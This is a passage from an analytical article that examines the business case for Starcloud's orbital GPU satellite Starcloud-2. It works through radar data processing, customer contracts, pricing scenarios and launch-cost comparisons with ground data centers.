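| Cloud capacity | Crusoe | Both companies have announced it, without a price |
| Carrying other organizations' equipment | None | Johnston says the fees cover the development cost |
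| Storage and backup | None | An offer on Starcloud's website |
| Bitcoin mining | None needed | A plan that Johnston announced in March 2026 |

### From radar echoes to a ship's position

Radar offers the clearest reason to put a computer in orbit because it produces so much data. The example below uses the 5 gigabytes a second that Johnston gave Sequoia Capital, although he said about 10 in NVIDIA's post. The actual rate depends on the radar and how its operator uses it.

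Suppose a customer wants to find every ship in a strip of sea 420 kilometers long and 20 kilometers wide, which a radar satellite passes in one minute. The image has one-meter pixels. The volumes after the first step are estimates.

1. The radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. One minute produces 300 GB. No ship is visible yet, because each ship's echoes are spread over thousands of pulses.
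2. The radar satellite sends the raw data to Starcloud-2 by laser, which takes 96 seconds at full speed.
3. A GPU combines the echoes into an image of 8.4 billion pixels. While the software still needs the exact timing of each echo, a pixel takes 8 bytes and the image 67 GB. Once only the brightness matters, 2 bytes are enough and the image shrinks to 17 GB.
4. A detection model looks for bright shapes on dark water and cuts out a small picture of each one. Pictures of 50 ships take up about 7 MB.
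5. The software compares the ships with the positions that large vessels report by radio. A ship that shows up on radar but reports nothing may be fishing illegally or evading sanctions.
6. Starcloud-2 sends the customer the position, time, length and heading of each ship. At 200 bytes per ship, the alert is 10 kilobytes, a thirty-millionth of the raw data.

In Johnston's own, larger example, a customer sends 10 terabytes of ocean data and gets back the location of one vessel. A radar would have to record for 33 minutes to collect that much, and most radars would spread the recording over several orbits.

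Starcloud also wants to detect wildfires, according to SpaceNews. Radar cannot measure heat, so this needs an infrared camera, which usually produces much less data. The last steps would be similar, with hot spots instead of ships. Speed matters more for fires because they can spread a long way in an hour.

To show that the service works, Starcloud would need to use data that arrived by laser and publish the time from the last echo to the alert. The customer could also send the same raw data to the ground and check whether the usual software finds the same ships.

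### Why not send the raw data down?

The saving is large compared with the radio links most of these satellites use today. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a radar satellite may get one gigabit a second while it is over a ground station, and that operators discard or never use 90 percent of what they collect. At one gigabit a second, the 300 GB in the example would need 40 minutes of contact, or four passes over a station, and the last of the data would arrive about five hours after the first. The 10 terabytes would need more than 22 hours of contact, or almost nine days at 15 passes a day.

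But a customer's satellite needs a laser terminal to use Starcloud-2, and the same terminal lets it send data to the ground through Starlink instead of over the slow radio. GPUs are far cheaper to rent on the ground, and the processing takes about as long in either place. If Starlink can deliver 300 GB to a data center as quickly as to Starcloud-2, processing the data in orbit saves no time.

A direct laser link between the two satellites would avoid this problem but would rarely be available. Two satellites in unrelated orbits 600 kilometers up are within 4,000 kilometers of each other only about 8 percent of the time, or two hours a day. Their laser terminals also have to be compatible. Johnston expects customers to connect through the Space Development Agency's network, whose lasers follow a different standard from Starlink's.

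The case for processing data in orbit then depends on Starlink's radio links to the ground, which have limited capacity and also serve millions of internet users. If SpaceX charges a lot to bring down a terabyte, customers will save money by shrinking the data first. Armed forces may also want the 10-kilobyte alert sent straight to a ship or an aircraft, which could receive it over almost any link. They may also want the service to keep working if an enemy attacks their ground stations. These are good reasons, but they apply to fewer customers than Starcloud's general claim about slow downlinks.

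Equipment carried on Starcloud-2 itself can connect to the GPUs by cable. SpaceNews reported that Starcloud expects such hosted payloads from defense and Earth-observation users. The satellite's dawn-dusk orbit provides poor light for ordinary cameras because the Sun is always near the horizon as seen from the ground below. Radar and infrared sensors can work without daylight, but a radar would compete with the GPUs for the satellite's 8 kilowatts of power.

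### Work for government agencies

In August, Dina reported that the two satellites would run inference for customers including US government agencies. Quartz (2026) had described Starcloud's first customers as military and government satellite operators. Johnston told SpaceNews in May that the company was working with "various Department of Defense entities", and said this was a much smaller market than the one it hopes to serve later.

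None of these accounts names an agency, a task or a price, and "working with" could mean anything from an unpaid study to a large contract. Secrecy may explain some of these omissions. But the Pentagon announces unclassified contracts of $7.5 million or more on the day it awards them, and smaller ones usually appear later in a public database, so a large unclassified award to Starcloud should be easy to find unless the company is a subcontractor.

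Agencies will also want to know who can see their data. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud encrypts data end to end, and that for some sensitive work the company doesn't know what its own computers are running. This is technically plausible, because recent Nvidia data-center GPUs can keep a customer's data in protected memory while processing it. Agencies also normally require a formal security authorization, and neither of Starcloud's 2026 funding announcements mentions one.

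Armed forces and intelligence agencies often pay for experiments that don't lead to further orders, so a first successful job would prove little about demand. A second, larger order from the same agency would be much better evidence.

### Crusoe's module

Crusoe is the only customer that has itself announced work on the satellite. In October 2025, it said its cloud software would run in a "dedicated module" on a satellite launching in late 2026 (Crusoe, 2025). Now that the launch has moved into 2027, Crusoe will probably miss its target of renting out GPUs in orbit by early that year.

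The announcement doesn't specify the number of GPUs or who is paying for them. Under Starcloud's planned "box" arrangement, Crusoe would supply the chips, which Johnston told GeekWire cost much more than the satellite. But he told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud would probably have to act as a cloud provider itself at first, because nobody will trust it with their chips until it proves its satellites work. Starcloud may therefore own the chips that Crusoe rents out.

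Few of Crusoe's ordinary customers seem likely to want GPUs in orbit. A company that needs a chatbot or a coding assistant can rent the same GPU on the ground, where it costs less and a technician can fix it. The first users will probably be researchers, companies that like the idea of computing in space, and satellite operators who want familiar cloud software. Crusoe will have found a real market if these customers are still paying after six months, when the novelty has worn off.

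### Crusoe's ten gigawatts

Johnston has also described a far larger agreement with Crusoe, which has almost nothing to do with Starcloud-2. He told GeekWire in December 2025 that it covers 10 gigawatts of power for five years from 2032, at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the total is

10,000,000 kilowatts × 43,800 hours × $0.03 = $13.1 billion.

Johnston called this a contract, but it is probably not binding. He told Sequoia Capital that the 3-cent price came from a letter of intent, and the total matches the letters of interest that Starcloud reported to the FCC. All three statements very likely refer to the same agreement. Two months before the GeekWire interview, Crusoe announced only that the two companies had "aligned" on powering larger data centers in space, and did not mention gigawatts.

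To deliver 10 gigawatts, Starcloud would need 50,000 Starcloud-3 satellites and 1,000 Starship launches. Starcloud-2 could not cover its costs at Crusoe's price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, because selling all the electricity it could generate in five years would bring in only about $10,500.

### Storage and backup

Starcloud's web page offers storage and backup, which suit a small satellite in some ways. A modern data-center drive can hold more than 100 terabytes, weighs a few hundred grams and uses very little power. A copy in orbit would also survive a fire, flood or burglary at the customer's data center.

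Starcloud's promise of a "sovereign" cloud is less convincing. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it, which for Starcloud-2 would presumably be the United States. American courts can also order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. Storing a foreign government's records on the satellite would therefore not put them out of reach of US law.

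The page also describes the storage as "highly redundant", which one satellite cannot be. Starcloud could and should keep several copies on different drives, since radiation can damage drives. But all the copies would be lost if the satellite failed, and they would burn up with it after about five years in any case. Keeping copies on a second satellite would help. A customer could test the service by storing a large file, waiting a year and checking that every byte comes back unchanged. To test whether the storage is independent of Earth, Starcloud would have to cut the link to the AWS region and show that the satellite can still return the file.

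### The bitcoin miner

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins as a reward.

Todd, a Bitcoin developer, proposed mining in space before Starcloud planned to do it. He suggested mounting mining chips on the backs of solar panels and pointed out that the chips need almost no communication with each other. Mining on Starcloud-2 would also need very little communication with the ground, because a miner would receive a short description of the next block and only occasionally send back a result. It could run on whatever power the GPUs didn't use and stop at any moment without losing work. The hardware is also cheap. Live Bitcoin News puts mining machines at between $600 and a few thousand dollars, compared with $30,000 or more for an Nvidia data-center GPU.

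Publicity was probably part of the appeal. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin to the Moon* (2026), a post on a mining-industry site, quotes Johnston's March announcement that "Starcloud will be the first to mine Bitcoin in space."

The income from mining Bitcoin would be tiny. If the chips need 20 joules for a trillion guesses, one kilowatt supports 50 trillion guesses a second. That might earn about $2 a day, though the figure changes constantly with Bitcoin's price and the competition. At that rate the miner would earn $3,650 over five years, while launching even a two-kilogram machine would cost about $15,000. An H100 rented out at $3 an hour would earn $72 a day and use less power. Johnston himself called the economics shaky, according to Live Bitcoin News, which reported that mining hardware might need launch prices closer to $200 per kilogram.

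It is unclear whether the miner is still on the equipment list. The Next Web included it in March, but Starcloud left it out of its own announcement that month. The web page does not mention it either, but its description dates from July 2025, before Johnston announced the plan. In August, neither SiliconANGLE's description of the satellite nor the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation* (2026) mentioned mining. Starcloud may have thought the miner too minor to include. If the engineers need to save weight or power, the miner is the easiest thing to remove.

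A claim to have mined bitcoin in orbit would also be hard to check. Mining alone with one kilowatt, the satellite would win a block about once in 400 years. It would have to join a pool, where miners share rewards, and the pool's records would show how much work the miner did but not where the miner was.

### Whether the contracts pay for the satellite

In March, Johnston said hosted payloads would pay for Starcloud-2, but in May he told SpaceNews that the satellite "will pay for itself" with signed contracts for cloud and edge services. (Edge services process data close to where a sensor collects it.) Both could be true, or he may count hosted payloads as edge services. The difference matters because an organization that rents space for its own instrument is paying for a ride, power and a connection, and may have no use for a Blackwell GPU.

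He also said in May that Starcloud can charge 100 or even 1,000 times the usual price per GPU-hour for edge work. He had told Sequoia Capital that military and similar contracts pay about 1,000 times as much as work on the ground.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that claim. Assume that Starcloud-2 has five GPUs, that each rents for $3 an hour at ordinary prices, and that customers use all of them around the clock for five years:

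5 GPUs × $3 × 43,800 hours = $657,000.

Five chips is a reasonable guess. GeekWire reported in December 2025 that the satellite would carry several H100s and a B200. That report is more specific than the later ones and makes the B200 the most likely Blackwell chip. At ordinary prices, the five chips would earn less than a fifth of the launch cost. They would earn about $66 million at 100 times the ordinary price, and $657 million at 1,000 times. The next table shows the earnings if customers use the chips only part of the time.

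| Share of GPU time sold | At $3 an hour | At $300 an hour | At $3,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $657,000 | $65.7 million | $657 million |
| 25% | $164,000 | $16.4 million | $164 million |
| 5% | $33,000 | $3.3 million | $33 million |
| 1% | $7,000 | $0.7 million | $7 million |

Starcloud has not published the satellite's cost, but a remark by Johnston suggests an upper limit. In December 2025 he told GeekWire that the company had raised about $34 million and was funded "through the next two launches at least". About $3 million of that had gone into Starcloud-1. The remaining $31 million was supposed to cover Starcloud-2 and probably a very similar satellite he has called Starcloud-2.1, so he expected to spend no more than about $15 million on each, including salaries. The delay has probably raised the cost since then, and customers may be supplying some of the hardware.

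Starcloud would have to sell 23 percent of its GPU time to take in $15 million at $300 an hour, or a little over 2 percent at $3,000 an hour.

Customers could accept these prices because they buy results, and a result takes little GPU time. If the radar job in the example kept one GPU busy for ten minutes, it would cost 50 cents on the ground, $50 at 100 times the ground price and $500 at 1,000 times. Commercial radar images can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, so an operator might well pay an extra $50 to learn about a ship several hours earlier, and some would pay $500.

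Finding enough of these jobs is harder. At $50 each, Starcloud would need 300,000 of them in five years, or about 164 a day. Starcloud-2 would have to receive 49 terabytes of raw data daily from satellites with laser terminals, which few radar satellites have today. At $500 each, 16 jobs a day would be enough. One government customer that monitors the ocean could order that many, so a single contract might pay for the satellite, but losing that customer could ruin the plan.

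High prices may not last either. Starcloud can charge them because there are so few powerful GPUs in orbit, and other companies are preparing to launch more. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, points to Blue Origin's Blue Ring, a spacecraft that hosts payloads and provides power, storage and edge computing. Sacra considers SpaceX the more serious long-term threat, because it could sell computing together with launch and communications. SpaceX also influences the cost of sending data down through Starlink and processing it on the ground, and a customer in no hurry will not pay more than that to process it in orbit.

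Johnston's claim is plausible for a satellite that costs $15 million or less, but so far his word is the only evidence for it. Starcloud could support the claim without naming any military customers by publishing the total value and length of the contracts and saying whether customers pay in advance or only once the satellite works.

### Competing with data centers on the ground

Johnston does not expect Starcloud-2 to compete with data centers on Earth, nor does he expect any satellite to train large models soon. He told Sequoia Capital that training a leading model might take 300 megawatts, the output of 37,500 Starcloud-2 satellites. He expects the biggest data center on Earth to use three gigawatts by the time anyone can assemble 300 megawatts in orbit.

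In August, however, SiliconANGLE reported that Starcloud-2 would run both training and inference. The training probably means adjusting small models for particular customers, which Starcloud says it has already done in orbit. The company still has larger ambitions, including a future Starcloud-4 that SiliconANGLE describes as having a solar array of 2.5 square miles.

Johnston is much more optimistic about ordinary inference. He expects satellites to handle any job that can tolerate a delay of 50 milliseconds, such as writing code, answering customer-service calls or generating video. High-speed financial trading and some games would stay on the ground. His forecast depends on launch prices falling to his break-even point of around $500 per kilogram.

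His own figures show where that number could come from. He told McKinsey that the power and cooling equipment for one megawatt of computing costs $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States, and would cost less than $5 million in orbit. Starcloud-3 would weigh 15 tons per megawatt, so launching it at $500 per kilogram would cost $7.5 million per megawatt, about what Starcloud would save on the equipment. The satellite's electricity would be free, while a one-megawatt data center paying 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the figure he gave Sequoia Capital, would spend $3.5 million on electricity in five years.

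The comparison is imperfect because Starcloud's satellites would last five or six years, whereas much of the power and cooling equipment in a data center lasts 15 years or more, and its owner can replace the chips without replacing that equipment. The last column of the table therefore counts only a third of the equipment's cost toward five years of computing. The table leaves out the chips because they cost about the same in orbit as on the ground.

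| Cost of one megawatt for five years | Orbit at $7,500 per kg | Orbit at $500 per kg | Ground, all equipment costs | Ground, a third of equipment costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or ground equipment | $5 million | $5 million | $12–15 million | $4–5 million |
| Launch | $112.5 million | $7.5 million | none | none |
| Electricity | none | none | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | $117.5 million | $12.5 million | $15.5–18.5 million | $7.5–8.5 million |

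At the estimated rideshare price for 2027, orbit costs much more than the ground however one counts the costs. At $500 per kilogram, orbit is cheaper only if the ground equipment is worthless after five years. If the equipment lasts 15 years, launch has to fall to about $170 to $230 per kilogram before the two cost the same. Adding 8 percent interest to both sides raises that range to roughly $230 to $320. Johnston gave Sequoia Capital a higher cost for ground equipment, $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, which would make the comparison more favorable to orbit, as would rising land prices. But his figure of less than $5 million for the satellite is a target for a design that Starcloud has not flown.

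Google's researchers reached a similar threshold in their 2025 study for Project Suncatcher. They estimated that launching and running a data center in orbit could cost about as much as the electricity for one on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. Google has reasons to want orbital computing to work, so its more demanding threshold deserves some weight. Outside opinion is still divided, and Wainscott-Sargent (2026), in *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?*, described a debate among experts over whether orbital computing is a new market or another hype cycle.

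Starcloud's energy prices are harder to defend than its $500 threshold. The Next Web reported a projected price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for Starcloud-3 with launch at $500 per kilogram. Each satellite would generate 8.76 million kilowatt-hours in five years and cost $1.5 million to launch, so launch alone would cost 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that energy would eventually cost "much lower than half a cent", including launch. Over five years, that would require launch prices below $15 per kilogram even if the satellites cost nothing to build.

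The 10-gigawatt agreement with Crusoe has the same problem. At $5 million per megawatt, the satellites would cost $50 billion before launch, nearly four times the $13.1 billion that Crusoe would pay for the power. Starcloud would have to charge separately for cooling and the use of its satellites, keep them working much longer than five years, or build them for a small fraction of its current target cost.

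Johnston told Sequoia Capital that if launch costs do not come down, "we're, like, a terrible business". Launch costs would have to fall to less than a thirtieth of the estimated 2027 rideshare price to reach Google's threshold.
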